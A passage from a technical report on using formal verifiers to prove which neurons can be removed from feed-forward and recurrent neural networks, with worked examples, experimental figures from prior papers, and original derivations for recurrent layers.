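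Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that the agent could really be in. It then samples hidden states and estimates the fraction that are realistic and lead to a forbidden action, given what the agent currently observes. The estimate comes with an error margin and a confidence level. Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing this fraction exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle such as 3SAT.

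An estimate like this distinguishes an agent that fails in one in a million realistic situations from one that fails in one in ten, which a yes-or-no verifier can't do. But an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the agent is safe. The sampling may miss a rare failure. The classifier also learns from the histories that the agent produced during training, so it may reject a hidden state that first arises after the environment changes.

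## How does verification find removable neurons in feed-forward networks?

A verification query usually restricts a network's outputs, but it can also restrict the output of a single hidden neuron. If a verifier proves that the neuron outputs zero for every allowed input, an engineer can delete it, and the smaller network computes exactly the same function on those inputs. Ordinary pruning doesn't guarantee this. It removes the connections or neurons that seem to matter least, often those with small weights, and then usually retrains the network to recover lost accuracy.

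Small weights can be a poor guide to which neurons are removable. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019) gives a tiny network in which two neurons, $v_2$ and $v_3$, always have the same value and feed a third, $v_4 = v_2 - v_3$, which is therefore always zero. All the weights in the network have the same magnitude, so pruning by weight would not single out $v_4$. Once an engineer deletes $v_4$, the neurons $v_2$ and $v_3$ no longer feed anything and can be deleted too.

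### Deleting dead neurons

A dead neuron is one whose output is zero for every allowed input. NNSimplify, a tool by Gokulanathan and colleagues, first runs the network on random inputs. Any neuron that outputs a non-zero value even once isn't dead, so the tool drops it as a candidate. For each remaining candidate, it uses a verifier to check whether any allowed input makes the neuron's output non-zero. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", meaning no such input exists, NNSimplify deletes the neuron. If the verifier finds such an input or runs out of time, NNSimplify keeps the neuron.

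These queries are smaller than queries about the network's output. A neuron depends only on earlier layers, so the tool can leave out everything after the candidate.

Gokulanathan and colleagues tested NNSimplify on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which are meant for drones with limited memory. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden ReLU neurons in six layers of 50. After 20,000 random inputs per network, 1,069 of the 13,500 hidden neurons were still candidates for removal. Marabou proved 535 dead, found counterexamples for 15, and reached its four-hour limit on the other 519. NNSimplify therefore removed 4% of the neurons on average. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 neurons, and the most any network lost was 29, or about 10%.

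The random inputs were good at finding candidates, since only 15 of the 550 that Marabou decided were not dead. Marabou timed out on another 519. Even if all of those were dead, the share of removable neurons would be only 7.8%, so a faster verifier could at most double the number removed.

The proofs also don't quite show that a neuron's output $v$ is always zero. Marabou can't express the condition $v \ne 0$, so NNSimplify used $v \ge 0.01$ instead. An "unsatisfiable" answer proves only that $v$ stays below 0.01. Gokulanathan and colleagues tried several thresholds on one network and removed almost the same neurons each time, so most of them are probably dead. A stricter query could test whether the neuron's weighted sum can be zero or more. If it can't, the ReLU output is exactly zero. However, this query would miss neurons such as $v_4$, whose sum is always exactly zero.

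### Folding a linear neuron into the next layer

*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) also removes neurons that aren't dead. If a ReLU neuron's sum is never negative, its output is a linear function of its inputs, so the next layer can compute that function itself.

Write the neuron as $v = b_v + \sum_i c_i x_i$, and suppose that a sum in the next layer is $u = b_u + c\,v + \sum_j d_j y_j$, where the $y_j$ are its other inputs. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

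$$u = (b_u + c\,b_v) + \sum_i c\,c_i\, x_i + \sum_j d_j y_j.$$

After the same substitution in every sum that uses $v$, nothing depends on $v$ any more, and an engineer can delete it.

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 3), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad u = 4v + 2y - 1.$$

The sum inside $v$ is always between 2 and 5, so $v = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3$, which gives $u = 8x_1 - 4x_2 + 2y + 11$. The neuron $y$ has to stay because its sum can be negative or positive.

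The new formula for $u$ uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly, so it needs connections that skip a layer. These can add more weights than folding the neuron removes. In the middle of three layers of 50 neurons, each neuron has 50 incoming and 50 outgoing weights. Folding one removes those 100 weights but can add a connection from each of the 50 earlier neurons to each of the 50 later ones, or 2,500 in all. Other folded neurons in the same layer share these connections, so the number of weights falls only if more than 25 of the 50 neurons are folded. Lahav and Katz report how many neurons they removed but not how many weights.

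*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) avoids the skipping connections by merging neurons. If the next layer has $n$ neurons, $n$ merged neurons can replace all the always-active ones, because each carries their combined contribution to one neuron in the next layer. In the paper's example, three always-active neurons contribute $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ to one output and $3x_1 + x_2 + 7$ to the other, so two merged neurons can replace them. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the first expression can fall to −1, which ReLU would replace with zero. So the method adds 1 to that neuron's bias and subtracts it again in the next layer. The method works backwards from the output layer, which is usually small, to keep $n$ low.

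Zhong and colleagues use this to prepare a network for a single verification query, so the smaller network matches the original only on that query's inputs. It has 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons on average, and α,β-CROWN verifies it about 1.5 times as fast as the original.

### Four kinds of redundancy

Lahav and Katz define four conditions under which a linear function can replace an activation function. Three of them require proving that a query is unsatisfiable.

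| Redundancy | What the replacement preserves | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | The neuron's own output | Can the neuron's sum leave one linear piece? |
| Forward | All values from some later layer onwards | Can the original and the modified network differ at that layer? |
| Result-preserving | The class with the highest score | Can the two networks choose different classes for the same input? |
| Relaxed | The neuron's output, up to a chosen error | None; bounds on the sum are enough |

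A phase-redundant neuron always stays on one linear piece of its activation function. For a ReLU neuron, a verifier can check whether the neuron's input sum can ever be positive and whether it can ever be negative. If the sum can't be positive, the neuron is dead. If it can't be negative, the neuron is always active and can be folded into the next layer. Zhong and colleagues point out that deciding whether a ReLU neuron is phase-redundant is NP-hard, so some queries may time out with any verifier.

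Forward redundancy covers some unstable neurons whose effects cancel out later. Take an input $x$ between −1 and 1, with two neurons in the first layer and two in the second:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad p = \mathrm{ReLU}(y + 1), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(y + w + 1).$$

Both second-layer sums are at least 1, so the output is $q - p = (y + w + 1) - (y + 1) = w$. Replacing $y$ with zero changes $p$ and $q$ whenever $x$ is positive, but never changes the output. To prove this, the verifier needs two copies of the network from $y$ onwards, one with $y$ set to zero, and both must receive the same input. A forward query is therefore larger than a phase query, which can leave out everything after the neuron.

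For result-preserving redundancy, the verifier compares two copies in the same way but checks only whether they choose the same class. In an example from Lahav and Katz, an input of 0.5 gives scores of 1.3 for the first class and 0.3 for the second. Removing one neuron changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.6, but the network still chooses the first class, and its choice also stays the same for every other allowed input. A proof that the original network's class is robust therefore also applies to the smaller network, although a proof about the scores themselves does not.

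Relaxed redundancy allows a small error. Suppose a ReLU neuron's sum $z$ lies between $lb < 0$ and $ub > 0$. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is

$$\ell(z) = \frac{ub}{ub - lb}\,z + \frac{-lb \cdot ub}{2(ub - lb)}, \qquad \text{with error} \quad \frac{-lb \cdot ub}{2(ub - lb)}.$$

For $lb = -1$ and $ub = 3$, the line is $0.75z + 0.375$. It is 0.375 too low at $z = -1$, 0.375 too high at $z = 0$ and 0.375 too low at $z = 3$. A straight line with a smaller maximum error would have to be higher at both ends and lower at zero, which is impossible. Replacing the neuron with zero could cause an error of 3, and passing its sum through unchanged could cause an error of 1.

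This line runs midway between the two parallel lines that Lin and Hong use to bound ReLU, so its error is half the gap between them. If $lb$ were −0.01 instead of −1, the error would be only about 0.005. Neurons that are almost phase-redundant are therefore the best candidates for relaxed removal.

All four definitions assume piecewise-linear activations. Lahav and Katz describe the extension to other functions as unfinished, so their method doesn't cover sigmoid or tanh. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) covers sigmoid neurons, many of which output almost exactly 0 or 1 for a given input. Its method merges neurons with similar outputs and adds an error bound, so a safety proof for the reduced network also holds for the original.

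### Results over the whole input domain

Lahav and Katz run fast tests before slow ones. They first use integer programming, with a short time limit, to bound each neuron's sum, and remove the neurons that these bounds prove phase-redundant. If the solver runs out of time, its best bound so far is still valid. They then rule out most of the other candidates by testing random inputs, and use Marabou to check the rest. They leave relaxed removals until last.

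On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, Lahav and Katz removed only slightly more than NNSimplify had.

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 4% | 0 |
| Dead and always active | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.0001 each | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.001 each | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.01 each | 4.9% | 525.1 |

Each relaxed removal adds its own error to any error that has already reached the neuron. Every later layer multiplies these errors by its weights and adds them up, and the bound assumes that they never cancel. Lahav and Katz say that their bounds are far from tight, so the true error may be much smaller than 525. But without a better bound, these removals would be hard to justify in a collision-avoidance system.

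### Slicing the input domain

A neuron that is unstable over the whole input domain may be stable on a small part of it. Lahav and Katz therefore divide the domain into parts and simplify a separate copy of the network for each. To process an input, a computer finds the part that contains it and runs the matching copy.

Lahav and Katz halved the range of each of the five inputs three times, which gave 8 intervals per input and $8^5 = 32{,}768$ parts. In *Network Simplification*, a set of slides about the method, they say they did this for only one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

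Integer programming alone proved that an average of 67.3% of the neurons were phase-redundant across all 32,768 parts. Lahav and Katz ran the full procedure on 50 randomly chosen parts, where it removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons. This total includes the 70.2% that were phase-redundant, which can be removed without changing the outputs at all. Removing the other 12.3%, which were result-preserving, guarantees only that the network still picks the same class. The 4.2% for the whole domain should therefore be compared with 70.2%. Always-active neurons made up about a fifth of the phase-redundant neurons in the small parts, a much larger share than in the whole domain.

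In the 50 sampled parts, the steps that take little computation classified most neurons. Integer programming proved 68.5% of them phase-redundant, and testing 100,000 random inputs per part showed that another 26.4% weren't. That left 5.1% for Marabou, which proved 1.7% phase-redundant.

Result-preserving neurons are harder to remove because two of them may each be removable alone but not together. Lahav and Katz therefore used simulation to choose a set of neurons, then verified the whole set with one query. This worked in 75% of the sampled parts. They report that it removed a further 24.6% of neurons in those parts, but that would average 18.5% over the whole sample, not 12.3%. One of these percentages may be calculated from a different total.

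The procedure removed every hidden neuron in some parts, leaving a single linear function, but only 58% of them in another.

Slicing makes each evaluation faster but takes much more storage. At the average removal rate, each part keeps about 52 of the 300 hidden neurons, so the whole collection has about 1.7 million neurons. Even if every part became linear, each would still need 25 weights and 5 biases. That is 983,040 numbers in total, about 74 times the 13,305 weights and biases in the original network. Lahav and Katz recommend slicing where storage is plentiful and speed is essential, so their recommendation doesn't cover a drone with limited memory.

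The number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so slicing suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each pixel in a 28 × 28 image once would give $2^{784}$ parts, or about $10^{236}$. Lahav and Katz suggest, but haven't tested, slicing a small layer in the middle of the network instead. A computer would run the original layers up to that point and then choose a simplified network for the rest.

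### How training affects exact removal

The share of removable neurons also depends on how engineers trained the network. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses integer programming to find neurons that are dead ("stably inactive") or always active ("stably active"). *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) made the search much faster by solving one optimisation problem for the whole network instead of separate problems for each neuron.

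Their algorithm starts with a list of the neurons that stay on one piece for every training example. It then searches for an input that moves as many of these neurons as possible to the other piece. The neurons that move are unstable, so the algorithm removes them from the list and searches again. If the solver proves that no input can move any of the remaining neurons, they are all stable.

The method worked on networks with up to five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. Serra and colleagues stopped increasing the size when most runs on handwritten digits exceeded three hours. They removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large digit networks, with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training. But these networks had been trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which discourages large weights, and almost nothing could be removed from networks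 trained without it.

When pruning by weight removed the same share of connections as exact removal, it kept 18% of those that Serra and colleagues had proved unnecessary.

Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the proof and treating a neuron as stable if it stayed on one piece for all the training images. On digit networks, this marked about 32% of the neurons as stable, and only a few of these switched pieces on the test images. A proof is harder because it has to cover every possible combination of pixel values, including images that look like noise.

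### Verified pruning in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved a lot since the ACAS Xu experiments. α,β-CROWN also supports convolutional networks and transformers, according to Ladner and colleagues. But recent work doesn't seem to have applied exact removal over a whole input domain to networks larger than those Serra and colleagues tested. The closest successor allows a small error and covers only inputs near chosen examples.

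In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task. They want to explain the network, not reduce the computation it needs, but their method is similar to Lahav and Katz's. They set one component's output to zero and use α,β-CROWN to compare the result with the original network. If the outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of the original's for every input near the given examples, they remove the component and try the next.

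For a handwritten-digit network, the components were neurons. For CIFAR-10, they were convolutional filters, each of which applies the same weights across an image.

| Dataset | Test | Average time | Components left | Circuits within tolerance for all nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Sampling | 0.3 s | 12.6 | 19% |
| Handwritten digits | Verification | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
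| CIFAR-10 | Sampling | 0.2 s | 16.5 | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Verification | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |

Verification left about three more components in each circuit than sampling did, but most of the smaller circuits from sampling failed on some nearby input. Verification also took thousands of times as long, and each circuit covers only a small set of inputs.

A search that removes components one at a time can also stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. The network combines these outputs with exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the network always outputs $x_2$. Removing any one component breaks the network, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together doesn't. To measure how much such a search might miss, they also compute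 a lower bound on the size of the smallest valid circuit. In some runs, the circuit they found matched this bound, so no smaller valid circuit existed.

Other recent work verifies a network after it has been compressed. *MUC-G4* (2025) does this by reusing parts of the original network's proof. The reuse works better for quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) than for pruning, because pruning changes more of the neurons' phases. *MUC-G4* says its overall speed may be unsatisfactory, largely because it uses a conventional linear programming solver.

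A proof about the pruned network can also apply to the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a bound $\tau$ on how far any output score of the two networks can differ. The gap between the top two scores can then differ by at most $2\tau$, so if the correct class always leads by more than $2\tau$ in the pruned network, it also has the highest score in the original.

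Some recent methods remove neurons only to make other calculations faster. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer et al., 2026) removes always-active neurons before solving a semidefinite program. This more than halves the computing time for one version of the program, but gives a somewhat weaker bound. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) changes biases so that unstable neurons become stable. This made some optimisation problems 40% to 50% faster to solve, but the method relies on sampled inputs and only "largely" preserves the network's function.

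## Which of these removals carry over to recurrent networks?

Lahav and Katz tested only feed-forward networks. In their survey of related work, they note that verification methods exist for recurrent networks, which "could potentially also be simplified", but they don't explain how. A search of arXiv found no later paper that uses a verifier to remove neurons from a recurrent network, although one may have appeared elsewhere.

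The closest published result, which removes stored values without a verifier, concerns echo state networks. Their recurrent weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. In *Echo State Networks*, Bugliari Armenio, Terzi and colleagues (2019) modelled a chemical process with a network of 300 neurons. They trained it with a penalty that pushes output weights towards zero, then removed the part of the state that should have had no effect on the output, which left 188 neurons.

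This cut wasn't exact, because the missing values affected the output. It lowered the score from 71.75% to −596% on the paper's scale, where a perfect prediction scores 100% and always predicting the average scores 0%. Retraining the output weights raised the score to 79.26%, close to the 81.15% of an ordinary network with all 300 neurons.

*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) also shrinks the state of a recurrent model, with a small loss of accuracy. It leaves reducing the number of neurons to future work.

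Except where they name a source, the arguments below are therefore original derivations, with no experiments behind them yet. They assume one recurrent layer of $n$ neurons and a linear output:

$$h_t = f(W x_t + H h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = C h_t + d, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Row $k$ of $H$ holds the recurrent weights into neuron $k$, and column $k$ holds the weights through which neuron $k$'s stored value affects the layer at the next step.

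### Simplifying the unrolled network is a different task

An unrolled recurrent network is an ordinary feed-forward network, so existing tools can simplify it, which may speed up a proof. Zhong and colleagues report that their reduction speeds up three verifiers: α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and PRIMA. The simpler structure of the reduced networks also lets some tools verify networks they couldn't handle before.

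But deleting a neuron from only some of the unrolled copies, as in the earlier example with the neurons $a$ and $b$, does not produce a smaller recurrent network. The copies are no longer identical, so each step needs its own weights.

Unrolling a recurrent network to remove neurons can take more storage than it saves. A layer with 10 neurons has 100 recurrent weights, whatever the length of the sequence. Suppose an engineer unrolls it for 20 steps and removes half the neurons from every copy. Each of the 19 sets of connections between successive copies still has 25 weights, for a total of 475. The simplified network also can't process sequences of more than 20 inputs.

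To shrink the recurrent network itself, we need a removal that is valid at every step for which the network will run.

### Dead and constant neurons

If neuron $k$ is dead at every step, it contributes zero to the sums of the other neurons. An engineer can delete row $k$ of $W$ and $H$, the bias $b_k$, and column $k$ of $H$ and $C$. The remaining neurons keep exactly the same values, because their sums at the first step don't involve stored values and so don't change, and if their values are unchanged at one step, their sums are unchanged at the next. In a layer of 128 neurons, each deletion removes 255 of the 16,384 recurrent weights.

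Deleting a neuron can make others useless. Gokulanathan and colleagues look for neurons with no outgoing connections left, but in a recurrent network this misses some useless neurons, such as a neuron that feeds only itself or two neurons that feed only each other. The rule for recurrent networks is to delete every neuron that has no path of non-zero weights to the output. A simple graph search finds these neurons without a verifier. Deleting them can't affect the remaining neurons, because any neuron that feeds a remaining one also has a path to the output, so it is kept.

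Some neurons have a constant nonzero output $c$. In a feed-forward network, we can delete such a neuron after adding its contribution to the next layer's biases. In a recurrent network, we add $c$ times column $k$ of $H$ to the recurrent bias $b$, and $c$ times column $k$ of $C$ to the output bias $d$, and then delete neuron $k$. The new output bias is correct at every step, but the new recurrent bias is wrong at the first step because the neuron's stored value is still zero.

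For example, let $k_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(2)$, which is always 2, and let the output be

$$s_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,s_{t-1} + k_{t-1} + x_t).$$

Moving $k$ into the bias gives $s_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,s_{t-1} + x_t + 2)$. If every input is 1, the networks run as follows.

| Step | Original | Bias moved, start at 0 | Bias moved, start at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
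| 3 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Without a correction, the error here halves at each step. If the recurrent weight were 1 instead of 0.5, an error of 2 would remain for the whole sequence.

One correction is to store the original biases and use them only at the first step. Another is to change the starting state, as in the last column. If $H'$ is the matrix for the remaining neurons and $g$ is what remains of column $k$, the new starting state $s$ must satisfy $H's = -c\,g$, so that its contribution cancels the extra bias at the first step. Such a state exists if $H'$ is invertible.

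Constant non-zero neurons are probably rare in trained ReLU networks. At the first step, a neuron's sum depends only on the input, so it can be constant and positive only if every input that varies has a weight of zero or the input terms cancel. The terms can't cancel when the inputs can vary independently.

### Equal neurons and linear combinations

Gokulanathan and colleagues also suggest merging neurons that always have the same value and removing neurons that are linear combinations of others, but tested neither. Both ideas carry over to recurrent networks.

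Suppose neurons $j$ and $k$ are equal at every step. Their joint contribution to neuron $i$ is

$$H_{ij}h_j + H_{ik}h_k = (H_{ij} + H_{ik})\,h_j,$$

so we can add column $k$ of $H$ to column $j$, do the same in $C$, and delete neuron $k$. The first step needs no correction because both stored values start at zero.

Sometimes the weights alone are enough to prove that two neurons are equal. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, divides each layer of a feed-forward network into groups. The neurons in a group must have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same total weight from each group in the layer before, so they always have equal values even if their individual weights differ. In Prabhakar's example, one neuron has weights of 1 and 3 from a group of two, and another has weights of 2 and 2. The merged neuron has a single weight of 4.

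A recurrent layer feeds itself, so one grouping has to work for both the old state and the new one. Take Prabhakar's weights, divided by ten:

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1\,p_{t-1} + 0.3\,q_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.2\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,q_{t-1} + x_t).$$

Both neurons start at zero. If they are equal at one step, both sums at the next step are $0.4\,p_{t-1} + x_t$, so they stay equal. One neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.4 can replace them.

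We can find such groups by first grouping neurons with the same bias and input weights. We then split any group whose members receive different total weights from some group, and repeat until no group needs splitting. This takes at most $n-1$ splits and finds the smallest network that this kind of grouping can produce, though a smaller equivalent network may exist. Biologists use a similar idea for gene networks. According to *Fibration symmetries uncover the building blocks of biological networks* (2020), genes that receive equivalent inputs have synchronised activity, so a model can collapse them into one.

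Trained networks may contain few groups of neurons that can be merged exactly. Prabhakar notes that exact merging achieves little in many networks. For echo state networks, which use tanh, Bugliari Armenio and colleagues state that no smaller network is equivalent if every neuron and the input have non-zero output weights, and that ordinary training usually produces such weights. They must also be assuming that random weights rule out coincidences such as two identical neurons, which could be merged even if their output weights were non-zero.

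A verifier can find redundancies that aren't visible in the weights because they depend on the allowed inputs. Suppose two inputs $x_t$ and $z_t$ are always between 0 and 1, and three neurons compute

$$a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,a_{t-1} + x_t), \quad e_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,e_{t-1} + z_t), \quad u_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,u_{t-1} + x_t + z_t).$$

No sum is ever negative, so $u_t = a_t + e_t$ at every step, and an engineer can delete $u$. A neuron that received $u$ with a weight of 3 now needs 3 added to its weights on both $a$ and $e$. The equality could fail if inputs could be negative. For example, $x_1 = 1$ and $z_1 = -1$ would give $a_1 = 1$ and $e_1 = 0$, but $u_1 = 0$.

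If the linear combination includes a constant, the constant needs the same first-step correction as a constant neuron.

### Why folding fails

In a feed-forward network, the next layer can absorb an always-active neuron because the neuron is a linear function of values that are still available. In a recurrent layer, let $v$ be an always-active neuron with input weights $w$, recurrent weights $r$ and bias $\beta$. When the next step uses its stored value, that value is

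$$v_{t-1} = w^\top x_{t-1} + r^\top h_{t-2} + \beta.$$

Replacing $v$ would require the previous input and the state from two steps back, which the network no longer stores. Storing them would take more memory than storing $v$.

No better formula can solve this in general. Consider a network whose only neuron is $v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,v_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs between 0 and 1 and with $v_t$ as its output. The neuron is always active, so its ReLU has no effect, but the network still needs the neuron's stored value. After the inputs 1 and then 0, the output is 0.5, while after 0 and then 0 it is 0. The current input is 0 in both cases, so a network without stored values would give the same output for both.

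The merging method of Zhong and colleagues doesn't help either. It can need as many merged neurons as the next layer has neurons. Here the next layer is the recurrent layer itself, so the merged neurons could outnumber the ones they replace.

Folding does work if column $v$ of $H$ is zero, meaning $v$ feeds only the output. The output at step $t$ uses $v_t$, which depends on $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, and both are still available. After folding, the output needs direct connections from the current input and the previous state. Jacoby and colleagues' definition already allows connections from the previous state to the output. The new connections can add more weights than folding one neuron removes. But all the folded neurons share them, so folding at least as many neurons as the network has outputs always reduces the total number of weights.

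The same exception covers any neuron that affects later layers only within the current step, which includes most neurons in the speaker-recognition networks of Jacoby and colleagues. The proof would still have to cover every state the recurrent layers can reach, because those states determine the later layers' inputs.

An engineer can also remove an always-active neuron if other neurons already store the same information. In the previous example, $u$ is always active and equals $a + e$, so the engineer can delete it.

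Losing most folding may not matter much when the allowed inputs are broad, since Lahav and Katz found very few always-active neurons over a whole input domain. They found many more over small parts of the domain, so the loss could be greater for a network simplified only for inputs near one sample. No comparable figures exist for recurrent networks.

### Removals that change the state

All the valid removals so far leave the remaining neurons' values unchanged. Removing a forward-redundant neuron, however, changes some later values before the effects cancel.

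In a feed-forward network, once the effects of a removal cancel in one layer, they can't reappear in later layers. In a recurrent network, a change can cancel in the current output but remain in the state. If ten neurons form a chain, each copying the stored value of the one before, a change at the start of the chain reaches the end about ten steps later. A test that compares outputs over only five steps would miss it. A proof therefore has to show that the change doesn't affect the output at any later step.

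The change doesn't have to disappear from the state. Consider four neurons with inputs between −1 and 1:

$$y_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t), \qquad w_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_t),$$

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,p_{t-1} + y_{t-1} + 1), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,q_{t-1} + y_{t-1} + w_{t-1} + 1).$$

The output is $q_t - p_t$. Removing $y$ changes both $p$ and $q$, but always by the same amount.

| Step | Input | $p$ and $q$, original | $p$ and $q$ without $y$ | Output of both networks |
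|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.25 and 3.25 | 1.75 and 2.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.125 and 3.625 | 1.875 and 2.375 | 0.5 |

To prove that this holds for every sequence, we run two copies of the network on the same inputs, one with $y$ and one without, and look for a relation between their states. A suitable relation is that $w$ is the same in both copies and so is $q - p$. It holds at the start. If it holds at one step, it holds at the next, because the sums of $p$ and $q$ are never negative and so

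$$q_t - p_t = 0.5\,(q_{t-1} - p_{t-1}) + w_{t-1}.$$

The relation also guarantees equal outputs, which completes the proof. The proof would have failed if it had required the two states to be identical, because $p$ and $q$ differ.

The last equation also allows a single neuron $r_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,r_{t-1} + w_{t-1})$ to replace $p$ and $q$, since their difference is never negative. That leaves two of the original four neurons, $w$ and $r$.

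*Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) describes this kind of replacement with a morphism, a function that maps the states of one system to states of another. Mapping a state and then running one step must give the same result as running one step and then mapping. A state and the state it maps to must also give the same output. Here the morphism maps $(y, w, p, q)$ to $(w, q - p)$, for states with $0 \le p \le q$.

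Grigoryeva and Ortega show that if the influence of old inputs fades, the system has a minimal version, with no unreachable states and no two states that always lead to the same outputs. But the set of states in this version may be complicated or even infinite-dimensional, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a ReLU network with fewer neurons.

An existing tool already compares two recurrent networks. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DiffRNN*, bound the difference between two networks that have the same structure but different weights, for sequences of a fixed length. A removal fits this form if we keep neuron $k$ but set its outgoing weights to zero. Write $\delta_t$ for the modified state minus the original state, $H'$ for the modified matrix, and $H_k$ for column $k$ of the original. Applying their equation to this case, the difference between the two networks' sums at step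 $t$ is

$$H'\delta_{t-1} - H_k\,h_{t-1,k}.$$

The second term is the missing contribution of neuron $k$, and the first carries earlier differences forward.

A verifier can prove much tighter bounds on the difference between two networks if it tracks the differences directly. Mohammadinejad and colleagues used POPQORN, the linear-bound verifier, to bound the difference between the outputs of two identical networks. It couldn't prove any bound below 2.0, although the true difference was zero. DiffRNN, which pairs each neuron with its counterpart and tracks the difference between them, could prove every positive bound.

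But DiffRNN keeps a separate interval for each difference, which isn't enough for the four-neuron example. Removing $y$ can lower both $p$ and $q$ by anything from 0 to almost 2. Separate intervals therefore allow the output to change by almost 2 in either direction, although it never changes. The proof requires a condition that links the two differences.

Testing single steps isn't enough for result-preserving redundancy either, where only the chosen class has to stay the same, because small changes can add up. Suppose a recurrent network adds up the scores for two classes over a sequence. One input gives the first class a lead of 1.0, which a removal reduces to 0.4. Another input gives the second class a lead of 0.7 with or without the removal. Both networks choose the same class on each input separately. But after both inputs, the first class leads by 0.3 in the original network and trails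 by 0.3 in the modified one. The relation between the two states therefore has to limit how far the two networks' scores can drift apart over the whole sequence.

### Combining several removals

Removing dead, constant, equal or linearly dependent neurons doesn't change the values of the remaining neurons, so these removals can't interfere with one another. Suppose a verifier has proved that neuron $k$ is dead and that neurons $i$ and $j$ are equal. Deleting $k$ doesn't change $i$ or $j$, so they are still equal and the engineer doesn't need a new proof. The combined removal is valid for as many steps as the proof with the shortest horizon covers.

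One formula covers all these cases. Let $h_K$ be the values of the neurons to keep and $h_R$ those of the neurons to remove, and suppose that at every step from the first onwards

$$h_R = A\,h_K + a.$$

For dead neurons, $A$ and $a$ are zero. For constant neurons, only $A$ is zero. For a neuron that equals a kept one, the row of $A$ contains a single 1. Substituting into the update gives

$$H' = H_{KK} + H_{KR}A, \qquad b' = b_K + H_{KR}\,a,$$

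where $H_{KK}$ holds the recurrent weights among the kept neurons and $H_{KR}$ the weights from the removed neurons to the kept ones. The output weights and bias change in the same way. At the first step, the network uses $b_K$ instead of $b'$. The activation function plays no part in the substitution, so all of this also holds for plain tanh networks.

The formula also shows which facts an engineer can't use together. If $u = a + e$, then $a = u - e$ also holds, but the engineer can remove only one of the three neurons, because every removed neuron has to depend only on neurons that remain.

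It also limits how many neurons can be removed. If the states the network reaches from the first step onwards span a flat set of dimension $r$, such as a line ($r = 1$) or a plane ($r = 2$), then at most $n - r$ neurons can be removed in this way. A few test runs can therefore show early whether a search is worthwhile. If the sampled states of a 128-neuron layer already span 120 dimensions, no verifier can find more than 8 removable neurons of this type.

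Forward and result-preserving removals are not always safe to combine, even when each has been proved safe separately, because they change values that other proofs rely on. If one class leads by 1.0 and each of two neurons contributes 0.6 to that lead, an engineer can remove either neuron without changing the class, but not both. It is therefore best to make the exact removals first. The verifier can then check all the remaining candidates together on the smaller network, using one relation between the states of the two copies.

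## How could a removal be proved for every time step?

Every exact removal depends on a fact about the stored values, for example that one neuron is always zero or that two are always equal. Simulation can suggest such a fact, and unrolling the network can prove it for a fixed number of steps. Induction can prove it for every step, but one fact may be true at the next step only if another is true now. Joint induction therefore proves several candidate facts together, and each proof may assume all of them at the previous step. Chip designers already remove redundant logic this way. The worked example and the estimates of the computation needed for recurrent networks are again original to this report.

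### The procedure

1. Run the network on many long sequences. List every fact that held throughout: neurons that stayed at zero, pairs that stayed equal, bounds that no value exceeded.
2. Drop any fact that is false in the initial state.
3. Assume all the remaining facts at one step. For each of them, ask a verifier whether any allowed input can make it false at the next step.
4. Drop every fact for which the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time.
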